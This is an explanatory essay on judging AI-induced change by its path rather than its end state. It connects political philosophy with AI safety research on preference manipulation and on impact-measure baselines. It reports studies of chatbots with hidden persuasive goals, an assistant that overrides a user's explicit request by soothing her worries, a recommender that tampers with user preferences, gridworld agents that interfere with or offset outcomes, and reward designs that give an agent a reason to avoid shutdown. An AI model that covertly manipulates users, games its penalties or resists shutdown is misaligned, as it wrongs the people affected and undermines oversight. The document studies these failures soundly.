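# Judging AI-induced change by the path taken rather than the destination reached

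## Two ways to judge a change

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems change their surroundings and sometimes the people who use them. A warehouse robot leaves the shelves in a different order. A chatbot that discusses a proposed law with a voter may make the voter more or less supportive of it. There are two ways to judge such a change. *Before-and-after evaluation* compares only the start state and the end state. *Path evaluation* considers properties of the steps that led to the end state, such as their speed, whether anyone could undo them and whether the people affected agreed. Political philosophers draw a related distinction between end-state and historical principles of justice.

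Before-and-after evaluation is the default, and reasonably so. It takes only two measurements, and for many changes nobody cares about the route. If someone moves a box, for example, it only matters that the box is on the right shelf and nothing broke. Some law also judges by outcome. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) points out that Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans subliminal techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Before-and-after evaluation has problems when two very different routes lead to the same end, or when the change affects the preferences that somebody would use to judge it.

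### States, actions and trajectories

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. A *state* is a description of how things stand at one moment, and an *action* is what the agent does then. The *agent's policy* is its rule for picking actions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) writes it as a mapping from states to actions. A *reward* is a number that marks how good a step was, and training pushes the agent towards actions that collect the largest total reward. A *preference* is a person's ranking of options. Designers often use reward as a stand-in for people's preferences, but the reward usually stays fixed even when those preferences change.

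A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions from start to end:

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $a_0$ the first action and $s_T$ the final state. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) includes a person's preferences and beliefs in the trajectory, along with the outside world, so a change of mind is treated like any other change of state.

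Before-and-after evaluation assigns a score $f(s_0, s_T)$ based on a trajectory's first and last states. If every trajectory under comparison starts from the same state, the score depends only on the final state and can be written $f(s_T)$. Path evaluation assigns a score $U(\tau)$ to the whole trajectory. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses this form to state what an AI system should aim for when preferences can change. Path evaluation can give different scores to two trajectories that share the same first and last states, which before-and-after evaluation must score equally.

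Anyone can turn a path evaluation into a function of the final state, though, by including the history in that state. If the description of the voter includes "reached this view after ten open exchanges", a comparison of end states will take that history into account. The distinction therefore depends on the convention that a state describes how things are and leaves out how they came to be that way.

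Engineers usually train agents with a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current step. Abel and colleagues studied tasks in which a designer ranks whole trajectories, and so can specify how the agent should reach a goal as well as which goal. They proved that some of these rankings cannot be reproduced by any Markov reward function.

Suppose, for example, that a system either asks a person's permission or does not, and then either pushes them towards a view or holds back. The designer wants pushing to earn more reward than holding back if the person said yes, and less if the system never asked. If the state does not record whether the system asked, pushing earns the same reward in both situations, and the same is true of holding back. Pushing would then have to earn both more and less than holding back, which is impossible. Storing the person's answer in the state solves the problem.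 A limit on speed needs no such record, because the size of a jump depends only on the states immediately before and after it.

Preferences create a further difficulty, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with a woman called Alice. She asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training aimed at her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. The change was a success by her final preferences but may well look horrifying by her original ones. Both verdicts come from before-and-after evaluation and differ only in which preferences they use. Path evaluation also takes into account that the assistant set aside her explicit request and got its result by soothing her worries.

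### From 40 to 70

Suppose Ruth and Omar each rate their support for a proposal at 40 on a 100-point scale. Ruth uses an assistant whose operator has secretly instructed it to promote the proposal. One slanted reply, in a conversation about something else, raises her support to 70. Omar asks his assistant about the proposal directly. In each reply, the assistant shows its sources and then asks whether he wants to go on. His support rises three points in each of ten exchanges, so he also finishes at 70.

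A before-and-after comparison gives both of them a change of 30 points and has nothing to add. Three properties of the path separate them:

- *Speed* is how much changes in each step or unit of time.
- *Reversibility* is the degree to which someone can regain an earlier state, or the options it offered, with attention to who can do so and at what cost.
- *Consent* is the agreement of the people affected to a step, given with knowledge of what the step is and with a real chance to refuse.

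| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end | 40 to 70 | 40 to 70 |
| Before-and-after score | +30 | +30 |
| Speed | 30 points in one step | 3 points a step, over ten steps |
| Reversibility | Low for Ruth, who does not know that anything moved her; the operator could try to push her back | High for Omar, who can stop at any step and go back over the sources |
| Consent | None | Renewed at each step |

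The entry on Ruth's reversibility shows why the definition has to specify who can reverse the change. Her support may be quite easy to lower again, but the operator holds the means of lowering it, and she has no reason to look for them.

The 30 points are for illustration, and measured effects are smaller, at least on average. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. The best evidence on covert influence comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income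 whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. On a 100-point scale, the covert shift would be a little over 1 point and the open one about 12.

Part of the gap arose because four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument, and because the instruction was deliberately restrained. Still, a covert jump like Ruth's is well outside what Velez and colleagues observed on average. Their experiment also paired speed and secrecy the opposite way from the example, with the slow influence hidden and the fast one open.

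### Fast, reversible and agreed are separate questions

It is tempting to treat speed as a proxy for the other two properties, on the thought that slow change leaves people time to notice and object. The evidence on chatbots does not support using it that way. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes a conversation of at most ten minutes that shifted people's reported value priorities towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points, compared with AI material they could not interact with. By the next task the shift had receded. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations shifted moral judgments and the shift was still there 14 days later. Both changes were quick, and only one of them went away by itself. (Lasting two weeks is not the same as being irreversible, either. Persistence concerns what happens if nobody intervenes,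 and reversibility concerns what somebody could do.)

Slow changes can be hard to undo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes love as a change that comes little by little. Smiling at a new acquaintance transforms nobody, and neither does having coffee or dinner with them. Each step is small and usually freely taken, but after decades the relationship has changed what each person wants and how they see the world. Ending it would be another upheaval rather than a return to their earlier selves. By contrast, surgery that gives a deaf adult hearing may change the patient abruptly, even though they can agree to it in advance, and their consent does not guarantee that the change can be undone.

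People cannot consent to influence they do not notice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested shopping chatbots under three kinds of persuasion, and in all three the chatbots influenced people substantially more often than people detected it. Warnings and "sponsored" labels appeared necessary but far from sufficient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion by the person's awareness and understanding, but notes that researchers disagree about how to apply this distinction in practice. The same difficulty affects any account of legitimate value change, meaning a change in values that came about by an acceptable process, whatever the new values are.

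Even speed has to be defined carefully. Kanwal and Tran propose limiting both the size and the speed of AI-induced preference change. At each moment, they measure the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and those under a baseline, the course of events used for comparison. They cap this distance at every moment to limit speed, and cap its sum over time to limit total change. Suppose Ruth and Omar would both have stayed at 40 without their assistants. The largest distance is then 30 for each of them, so the cap on speed permits both changes or neither.

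Adding up distances from the starting point can even favor the covert change. Over ten steps, Omar's distances are 3, 6, 9, up to 30, which add up to 165. If Ruth's covert push comes only at the tenth step, hers add up to 30. A budget of 100 would allow Ruth's covert jump and forbid Omar's open conversation. Other constraints in the proposal might still rule out Ruth's case, such as the rule that a system must not increase factual error. But a measure of speed has to compare each state with the one just before it, and on that measure Ruth's largest step is 30 points and Omar's is 3.

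### Measuring the path

Path evaluation requires more information than two readings on a scale, and researchers have begun to collect it. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 participants on questions of public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, either talked with a language model that had a hidden goal or read a one-sided set of information cards, and then rated their belief again. Those ratings are enough for before-and-after evaluation, but the team also counted how often the model used manipulative cues, because they hold that manipulation wrongs a person by bypassing their reasoning, even if it changes nothing. They call this *process harm* and distinguish it from *outcome harm*.

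How often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs. At least in these experiments, nobody could have inferred the path from the change in belief. Looking at the path is also practical, because developers can observe a model's conduct before release, when it has not yet affected the public.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in real life, applies path evaluation to values. Its rules for spotting distorted value judgments don't count a change of position as distortion if it came from genuine moral learning, where a user reflects on the AI's perspective and comes to feel that the new view is authentically their own. Two users could therefore end with the same opinion, with only one of their judgments classified as distorted.

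### Where the question arose

Four lines of work came to this question more or less separately. In research on the side effects of AI agents, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagined a robot that knocks over a vase in its way. They noted that penalising every departure from the starting state would make the robot resist changes it didn't cause. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) then introduced a test for side effects that an agent cannot reverse. In work on recommender systems, the programs that choose what a feed shows next, researchers worried that software trained for long-run success would shift people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes this incentive, and a simulated recommender learned to exploit it in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning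 Recommender Systems* (2021).

Work on corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to let people correct, redirect or stop it, began with *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). The paper required such a system to preserve its programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down even as it modifies itself. This condition applies to every step, not only the last. In philosophy, L. A. Paul's 2014 account of transformative experience concerned choices, such as becoming a parent, that teach people what they could not have known beforehand and change what they care about. The person who chooses and the person who lives with the choice may therefore judge it by different preferences.

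## Whether the path matters in itself

Someone who prefers Omar's route to Ruth's may think Ruth's assistant wronged her, whatever opinion she ended up with. Robert Nozick's theory of justice supports this view that the path matters in itself. Or they may think covert steering tends to leave people with worse opinions, and that nobody can check every opinion directly. Karl Popper's case for gradual reform supports the similar view that the path matters because nobody can reliably pick out good end states in advance.

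### Nozick on how people came by what they have

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asked when people have a right to what they own. On his *historical* view, the answer depends on how they got it: by justly acquiring something unowned, by a just transfer, or by recovering what someone had unjustly taken. An *end-state* principle considers only how much each person has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* compares three distributions of income among three people:

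| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 |
| D2 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 |
| D3 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 |

Someone who wants the largest total picks D2, and an egalitarian picks D1. Few people would still choose by the numbers alone if they knew how A was treated in each case. In D2, B holds A as a slave and C works as overseer. In D1, B and C subject A to something like slavery for one week a month, while in D3 A is free.

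The example proves less than it seems to, because slavery is a feature of the present arrangement as well as of its history. A fuller description of the end state would include it. Nozick's better-known example needs no hidden facts. It begins with whatever distribution the reader considers just. A million fans then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. The argument has four premises:

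1. The starting distribution is just.
2. People may do as they like with what they justly hold, as long as they do not unjustly impinge on others.
3. The fans' payments are choices of this kind.
4. A just start followed only by just steps leads to a just result.

So the new distribution is just, even though it no longer fits the pattern the reader prefers. If Chamberlain had stolen the same $250,000, everyone would have the same amount of money, but the distribution would be unjust.

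John Rawls, whose principle of raising the income of the worst-off as far as possible was one of Nozick's targets, replied that the principle governs a society's basic institutions and people's incomes over a lifetime. It doesn't require anyone to correct the distribution after every basketball game. On this view, Chamberlain earns the money under tax rules that everybody knows, so a 70% tax on it doesn't take anything that was fully his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests Nozick could answer that governments would have to keep revising those rules as the economy changed, which would bring back the unpredictable interference. Both sides are then arguing about a property of the path, which is whether people could see the interference coming.

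Premise 4 also depends on what counts as a just step. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a rolling pin that rolls downhill into the kitchen of a neighbour, who innocently mistakes it for one he had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, yet the pin is not the neighbour's. A just transfer seems to require something more, such as an informed and voluntary exchange, and Nozick never spelled out the requirements. Path evaluation would have the same gap if it checked only that nobody lied or used force.

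Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice help to separate cases where the path matters in itself from cases where it is a means to a fair result. *Perfect procedural justice* has an independent standard for a fair result and a procedure that is sure to meet it. If one person cuts a cake and another chooses, each gets at least half by their own estimate. *Imperfect procedural justice* has such a standard, but no procedure is sure to meet it. A criminal trial should convict all and only the guilty, and sometimes it fails. *Pure procedural justice* has no independent standard. A fair lottery makes its winner the rightful winner if the organisers ran it properly, and knowing who won does not reveal whether they did.

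The path has this kind of authority over the result only in pure procedural justice. Whether Omar's ten exchanges qualify depends on what he wants to settle. If he wants to know whether the proposal would raise unemployment, an open conversation resembles a trial, since it is a fallible way to reach a belief that evidence may later confirm or refute. If he wants to decide how much equality matters compared with growth, there may be no independent answer to check, so the assessment has to depend more on whether the conversation was fair. Most political opinions involve both kinds of question.

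### Popper on not knowing the destination

Nozick had another argument that did not rest on rights. He pictured cavemen sitting down to design the best possible society for all time, and asked whether our reasons for smiling at them don't apply to us as well. Popper had built a theory of reform on this sort of ignorance about three decades earlier. He opposed *utopian engineering*, which rebuilds a whole society to a blueprint, and recommended *piecemeal social engineering*, which changes one institution at a time and adjusts it in the light of the results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the materials for the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

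1. Societies are so complex, and our knowledge of them so incomplete, that nobody can foresee the full effects of a sweeping change.
2. Reformers therefore have to learn what works by trying things and correcting their mistakes.
3. When many institutions change at once, nobody can tell which change caused which effect.
4. Sweeping change also requires concentrated power, and authoritarian planners silence the critics who could tell them what is going wrong.

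Reformers should take small steps that they can test and correct, and aim at obvious evils such as poverty rather than at a perfect society. This advice does not imply that gradual change is valuable in itself, since a planner who knew the destination and all the side effects would have much less reason to go slowly.

Popper also noticed that when people fail to suit the plan, planners stop trying to build a society fit for people and try instead to "'mould' these men and women to fit into this new society". A planner who succeeded could point to a contented population, much as Alice's assistant could point to her satisfaction once she had stopped worrying about her diet.

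In *We can work it out*, Alexander (2024) shares much of Popper's doubt about what planners can know but rejects his conclusion. Popper wrote that we *cannot* have the knowledge that utopian planning needs, but his only reason was that we lack experience of such planning, which people could get. Alexander thinks Popper was probably right anyway, because Soviet planners tried. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev complained that sofas kept getting bigger and chandeliers heavier, since the planners measured success by the amount of raw material used.

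Alexander's main complaint is that Popper leaves out a third option, tackling a set of connected problems together without rebuilding everything. Alexander pictures a landscape in which each point is a combination of policies and height represents how well a society works. Reformers who only step uphill will stop at a nearby peak, which may be far below the highest one. Reaching a higher peak can mean going down first. Alexander's examples of larger moves that had public support are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the Attlee government's reforms after the Second World War.

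This is a good objection to a rule of reforming one institution at a time. It is weaker against Popper's demand for correction, because reformers who accept making things worse at first still need some way to find out whether they can reach something better than what they started with.

### Writing the path into the outcome

Once a state includes its own history, a comparison of end states can take the path into account. Some philosophers do the same with moral theories. *Consequentialism* is the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome, and to *consequentialise* a rival theory is to rewrite it in that form. James Dreier described the method in 1993, in a passage quoted in Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011), as taking the features of an act that are relevant under the theory and "build[ing] them into the consequences". For example, if breaking promises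 is wrong under the original theory, the rewritten version counts a broken promise as a bad consequence.

Brown treats the outcome of an act as the entire world that would exist if someone performed it. That world includes the hidden push that moved Ruth. Even so, the recipe does not work for every theory. Brown asked which ones survive the rewriting if consequentialism means that everyone should maximise a single complete ranking of worlds, and proved that a theory does so exactly when it meets three conditions:

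- *Agent neutrality*: whether an option is right does not depend on who is choosing.
- *No moral dilemmas*: in every choice, at least one option is right.
- *Dominance*: if one option is right and another wrong when both are available, the wrong one never becomes right while the other is still available.

A rule to bring about the world with the fewest covert pushes passes all three tests, but a rule against deceiving people yourself does not. Suppose Ann and Ben must each choose between the same two worlds: *x*, where only Ben deceives someone, and *y*, where only Ann does. The rule against deceiving requires Ann to choose *x* and Ben to choose *y*. No single ranking of the worlds can require both choices, because it would have to put each world above the other.

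Rules that accept "good enough" options can violate dominance. In Brown's example, an option is right if it produces at least 80% of the well-being of every alternative. Among options worth 100, 80 and 120, the cutoff is 96, so the option worth 80 is wrong. If the third option is worth 60 instead of 120, the cutoff drops to 80 and the option worth 80 becomes right, even though the option worth 100 is still available. A rule that permitted any route nearly as gentle as the gentlest one available would have the same structure.

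Consequentialists usually respond by letting the ranking vary from person to person. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Schroeder (2017) describes how this can accommodate an absolute ban on lying if each person assigns infinite disvalue to their own lies. Douglas Portmore gives a reason for such rankings in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*. He says Abe should not break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, because Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises. Brown answers that there is then no single good that everybody should maximise, so the theory is no longer consequentialist in Brown's sense.

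Rewriting a moral theory as a ranking of histories does not settle which histories are better. Somebody has to judge that hidden influence is worse than open conversation before the ranking can include it. Such rewriting is also so easy that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it can turn utilitarianism into a version of Kant's ethics by adding the assumption that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximises the balance of pleasure over pain. W. D. Ross thought that explaining an act's wrongness by the badness of what results gets the order backwards, since a broken promise is bad only because breaking it was wrong. Portmore and others reply that reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring one outcome to another.

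Carroll and colleagues make a parallel point in the mathematics of AI agents. They prove that any score $U(\tau)$ for whole trajectories can be turned into an ordinary reward. Let each state contain the full history so far, $h_t$, and pay the agent only at the end:

$$R(h_t) = \begin{cases} U(\tau) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The construction works for every $U$, so it does not help in choosing one. The team compares eight candidates and finds fault with all of them. Adding a person's preferences to the state has the same limit. The state would then record that Alice once wanted the assistant to refuse her requests for fast food and later did not, but that record would not determine which preference to use in judging what the assistant did in between.

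Carroll and colleagues assign the same scores to two of their examples. Bob does not want his feed to show him conspiracy theories, but he would want more of them if he came to believe them. Diana is tired and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but she favours the nudges once she is energised. In both cases, the first push scores −100 by the person's initial preferences, and each later push scores 100 by the preferences they have acquired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the feed to show Bob conspiracy theories, and no formula that uses only those scores can give both answers. More detail about the path, such as whether the influence works through true statements, might separate the cases, but someone would still have to decide that truth should count.

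### When path and destination disagree

Both arguments can be tested on cases that combine good and bad paths with good and bad destinations.

| | Good destination | Bad destination |
|---|---|---|
| Good path | Omar checks the sources and reaches a well-supported view | Leo agrees, step by step, to a habit that becomes an addiction |
| Bad path | A stranger drags an unconscious swimmer out of the sea | A hidden push leaves Ruth believing something false |

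Omar's and Ruth's cases are easy because we reach the same verdict whether we judge the path or the destination. Leo's case is harder. Suppose he starts betting small sums online. The company tells him the odds and the risk of addiction, and every week it asks whether he would like to raise his limit slightly. He says yes each time, and two years later he can't stop.

Nozick's premises may show that the company took nothing from Leo unjustly. They don't show that the result is good for him, because under premise 4 only justice carries over from step to step, and a just result can still be miserable. Leo's agreement probably wasn't real in the last few months, when the addiction had taken away his ability to refuse. But he freely made the early choices that led there, and a check on speed and consent at each of those steps would have found no problem.

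Popper would also object that Leo's route was gradual but not experimental in Popper's sense, since nobody changed course as the losses mounted. Small steps are useful because people can learn from them and act on what they learn. It also hardly matters how safe the early steps looked once the addiction is plain, because if a path is only a guide to an unknown destination, it no longer serves that purpose when the destination is known.

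However, a rule that required consent to every step would forbid rescuing the swimmer, and hardly anyone would accept that. The swimmer's thanks afterwards are also some evidence in favour of the rescue, because it didn't change the swimmer's values. Thanks from someone whose values the intervention had changed would be weaker evidence.

Now suppose the swimmer is conscious, understands the danger and has told the stranger to keep away. The destination is the same, a living swimmer on the beach, but many people would find a forced rescue much harder to justify. Anyone who judges the two rescues differently gives the path some weight beyond whether it gets the swimmer ashore. A consequentialist can also judge them differently, by counting the overruled refusal as a bad part of the outcome.

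A state can also reach a good condition by a bad path. A gang might build a powerful state through years of murder and plunder, then have a sudden change of heart and use it only to protect people's rights. Nozick seems committed to the view that the state's legitimacy depends on its origins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it more plausible that legitimacy depends at least mainly on how the state behaves now. That seems right, but the gang's surviving victims still have claims against those who profited, and Nozick's principle of rectification allows for such claims. A bad path can therefore leave people owed redress even when nobody has good reason to undo the result.

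### Constraint, evidence or one good among others

The role someone gives the path makes a practical difference. Suppose an AI assistant could secretly steer one user's opinion and thereby prevent a rival system from secretly steering two other people.

If consent is a *constraint*, a limit on what an agent may do even for a good end, the assistant must leave the user alone. Nozick called such limits *side constraints*, and his argument supports treating consent as one. The case of the unconscious swimmer suggests that this constraint needs exceptions, at least where nobody can ask the person. If consent is instead *one good among others*, one violation is better than two, and the assistant should go ahead. The contrast between the two rescues supports counting consent as at least one good among others, but it cannot show whether its weight is ever absolute.

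If the path matters only as evidence about the destination, how we should judge secret steering depends on how it usually turns out and how much anyone can know beforehand about the particular case. Popper's argument supports treating the path as evidence. The argument is strong when designers cannot predict what their system will do to people, and it weakens as their predictions improve.

These roles are compatible. Even Nozick let results matter in one case, requiring people to compensate anyone left worse off overall by their otherwise just acquisitions. Similarly, a designer could forbid an assistant to steer anyone secretly and still judge its open conversations partly by their results.

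## What a change is compared with

A change has to be measured from some baseline, whether one judges the whole path or only its two ends. Ruth's support for the proposal rose from 40 to 70, but suppose a televised debate in the same week would have raised it to 60 without her assistant. The change attributed to the assistant is then 30 points if measured from where she started, but only 10 if measured from where she would otherwise have been.

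Most work on baselines concerns robots and breakable objects, which are easier to simulate than voters. It belongs to research on *impact measures*, penalties that designers add to an AI agent's objective so that it does not change its surroundings more than the task requires. An impact measure has two parts: the baseline, and a *deviation measure*, which is a rule for scoring how far the current state is from the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward for an action as

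$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the action, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ is the deviation between them, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. If a robot would lose 1 point by walking round a vase and 5 points in penalties by breaking it, it walks round. If making an omelette earns it 50 points and breaking the eggs incurs a penalty of 5, it makes the omelette. A ban on all irreversible actions would protect the vase, but it would also forbid the omelette, however large the reward.

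Researchers have mainly used three baselines:

- The *starting state*, $s_0$, is how things stood when the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline, $s_t^{(0)}$, is how things would stand now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline, $s_t^{(t-1)}$, is how things would stand now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

### The sushi and the vase

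The starting state is the baseline closest to before-and-after evaluation. Amodei and colleagues foresaw a problem with it, which Krakovna and colleagues later demonstrated in a *gridworld*, a small simulated world of squares. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner, moving one square after each of the agent's actions. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt.

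Once the diner eats the sushi, the states in which it exists can no longer be reached. This counts as a loss when compared with the starting state, so the agent lowers its penalty by taking the diner's food off the belt. The researchers call this *interference*. The inaction baseline removes the incentive, because the diner would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed a version of the inaction baseline in which nobody ever turns the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined sending the switch-on signal through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI would then compare the likely future if the signal passes with the likely future if it doesn't.

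Armstrong and Levinstein compared probabilities because small differences grow. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because of the apricots in it, and Alice wins by that one vote. The breakfast changed who governs, but they didn't want to count it as high impact, since many other small things could have changed the result of such a close election. On their account, the difference that matters is the one somebody could have predicted beforehand.

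The inaction baseline has its own flaw, which Krakovna and colleagues showed with a second conveyor belt. This belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step after the rescue. Its best plan is to save the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. This is called *offsetting*, in which an agent undoes the effects of its own earlier actions.

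For both gridworlds, the team trained agents by tabular Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated future reward for each action in each state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with no random exploration in the last 1,000. The researchers averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that 1 stood for the desired behaviour and 0 for the bad behaviour. The agents did not observe this score. With relative reachability, a deviation measure based on how much harder it has become to reach other states, the results were:

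| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 | High |
| Inaction | Near 1 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | Near 1 | High |

In both worlds, an agent with no penalty did better than one with the wrong baseline. The weight of the penalty does not explain this, because the team tried eight values of $\beta$, from 0.1 to 300, and kept whichever performed best. A score of 0 therefore means that none of them prevented the bad behaviour. Even a light penalty can lead the agent to misbehave, because it loses no task reward by doing so. The route past the sushi is no longer than the other route, and the agent keeps its 50 points after it returns the vase to the belt.

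The failures also depend on the deviation measure. A cruder measure, which records only how hard it is to return to the baseline state, did not produce interference in the sushi world. The starting state was unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and could not influence the agent's choices. Offsetting requires a baseline that lacks the task's results and a penalty that applies to them. In the vase world, the agent did not offset when the measure ignored reversible changes and counted only losses, because taking the vase off the belt then incurred no penalty and left nothing to undo.

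### Judging one step at a time

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced stepwise inaction to stop offsetting, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant in a later version of their paper. When the agent lifts the vase off the belt, this action is compared with leaving the vase there, so the agent receives a single penalty when it earns the reward. At the next step, the vase is already safe and would stay safe if the agent did nothing. Doing nothing therefore incurs no penalty, and putting the vase back would count as a new deviation.

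Turner and colleagues tested the baselines in their own gridworlds, changing only the penalty's baseline. Their agents planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the world. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent stopped a pallet that was on its way to a person. When the baseline was inaction since the start, the agent rescued a vase and then put it back on the belt. With stepwise inaction, it did neither. Since these agents planned instead of learning by trial and error, the two failures do not seem to be specific to one training method.

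Of the three baselines, stepwise inaction is closest to path evaluation because it compares each action with doing nothing instead. But a comparison made immediately after an action misses the action's later effects. If an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building, the vase is still intact one step later. When the vase reaches the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step, so the baseline includes the broken vase and the agent is not penalized for it.

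The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a simulation of what follows if the agent does nothing from now on. The designer runs one rollout from the state after the agent's action and another from the state that would have followed if it had done nothing. The falling vase breaks only in the first rollout, and this difference counts against the decision to drop it. Turner and colleagues compared the two rollouts at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead summed the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones.

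Rollouts don't solve the whole problem, as Krakovna and several co-authors showed two years later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that has to go to a shop. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors. The stepwise penalty works as follows:

1. The agent opens the door. The rollout predicts a broken vase, and the agent pays the penalty.
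2. The agent is now outside with the door open. If it does nothing, the vase will break, so the broken vase has become the baseline.
3. Leaving the door open therefore costs nothing more, and closing it does not refund the penalty from the first step.

The agent has no reason to close the door. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, 2020) gives a more alarming version, in which a car accelerates along a straight road towards a red light and a pedestrian. The car incurs the penalty for the predicted collision when it speeds up. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the penalty gives the car no reason to brake.

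A comparison with inaction since the start would favour closing the door and stopping the car, because without any action the vase would be whole and the pedestrian alive. But closing the door is also offsetting, like putting the rescued vase back on the belt. Saving that vase was the purpose of the task, whereas opening the door was only a means to get to the shop. Inaction since the start creates an incentive for both kinds of undoing, which stepwise inaction removes.

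The 2020 paper recommends going back to a comparison with inaction since the start, and using the task reward to protect the purpose of the task. The agent would earn a little for every moment the vase is whole, instead of 50 points for rescuing it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that many tasks have no distinct finished state to reward. They add that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore the harmful side effects of the finished state, and that an agent that keeps earning reward after the job is done has a reason to avoid shutdown. They conclude that offsetting is unsolved. They suggest drawing a causal graph of the task, protecting whatever follows from reaching the goal, and letting the agent undo the rest. Somebody has to supply the graph, and they leave open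 how to extend the method to tasks without a goal state.

### When doing nothing causes the crash

Both inaction baselines rest on the assumption that doing nothing is a sensible point of comparison. It usually is for a cleaning robot, but a driver who lets go of the wheel almost anywhere on a winding road will crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in their first paper that a stepwise penalty would then not apply to spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it suits only driving, and the researchers wanted a rule that works for any task.

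Starting the comparison earlier does not always help. Lindner and colleagues note that if an AI takes over from a human driver at speed, doing nothing from the first moment is also disastrous. They think a baseline should represent a safe course of action. The 2020 paper holds that it should represent only what happens by default, safe or not, so that the agent isn't blamed for events it did not cause. That view works well for the sushi but badly for the car, because once the agent is driving, the default is a crash that everyone would blame on the agent.

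"Doing nothing" can also mean either that the AI is present but idle or that it was never installed, and the difference matters when the AI replaces a person. For example, an AI might watch hospital patients at night in place of a nurse. If the baseline is an AI that is switched on but silent, nobody is watching the patients, so the AI can miss an emergency without penalty. If the baseline is a hospital that never installed the AI, the nurse would have been there, so a missed emergency is a serious deviation. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world without the AI. The gridworld experiments used an agent that was present but idle, which is much easier to simulate.

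The breakfast problem also arises here, because in a chaotic environment almost any action, even moving about, leads to a future that differs in countless details from the one without it. Lindner and colleagues argue that a heavy penalty on these differences will stop the agent from acting at all, while a light one may allow real harm. Better prediction makes this worse, because the agent can foresee more of the differences. Lindner and colleagues favour Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities, which averages over disturbances the agent did not cause, but in 2021 they knew of no concrete method that used it.

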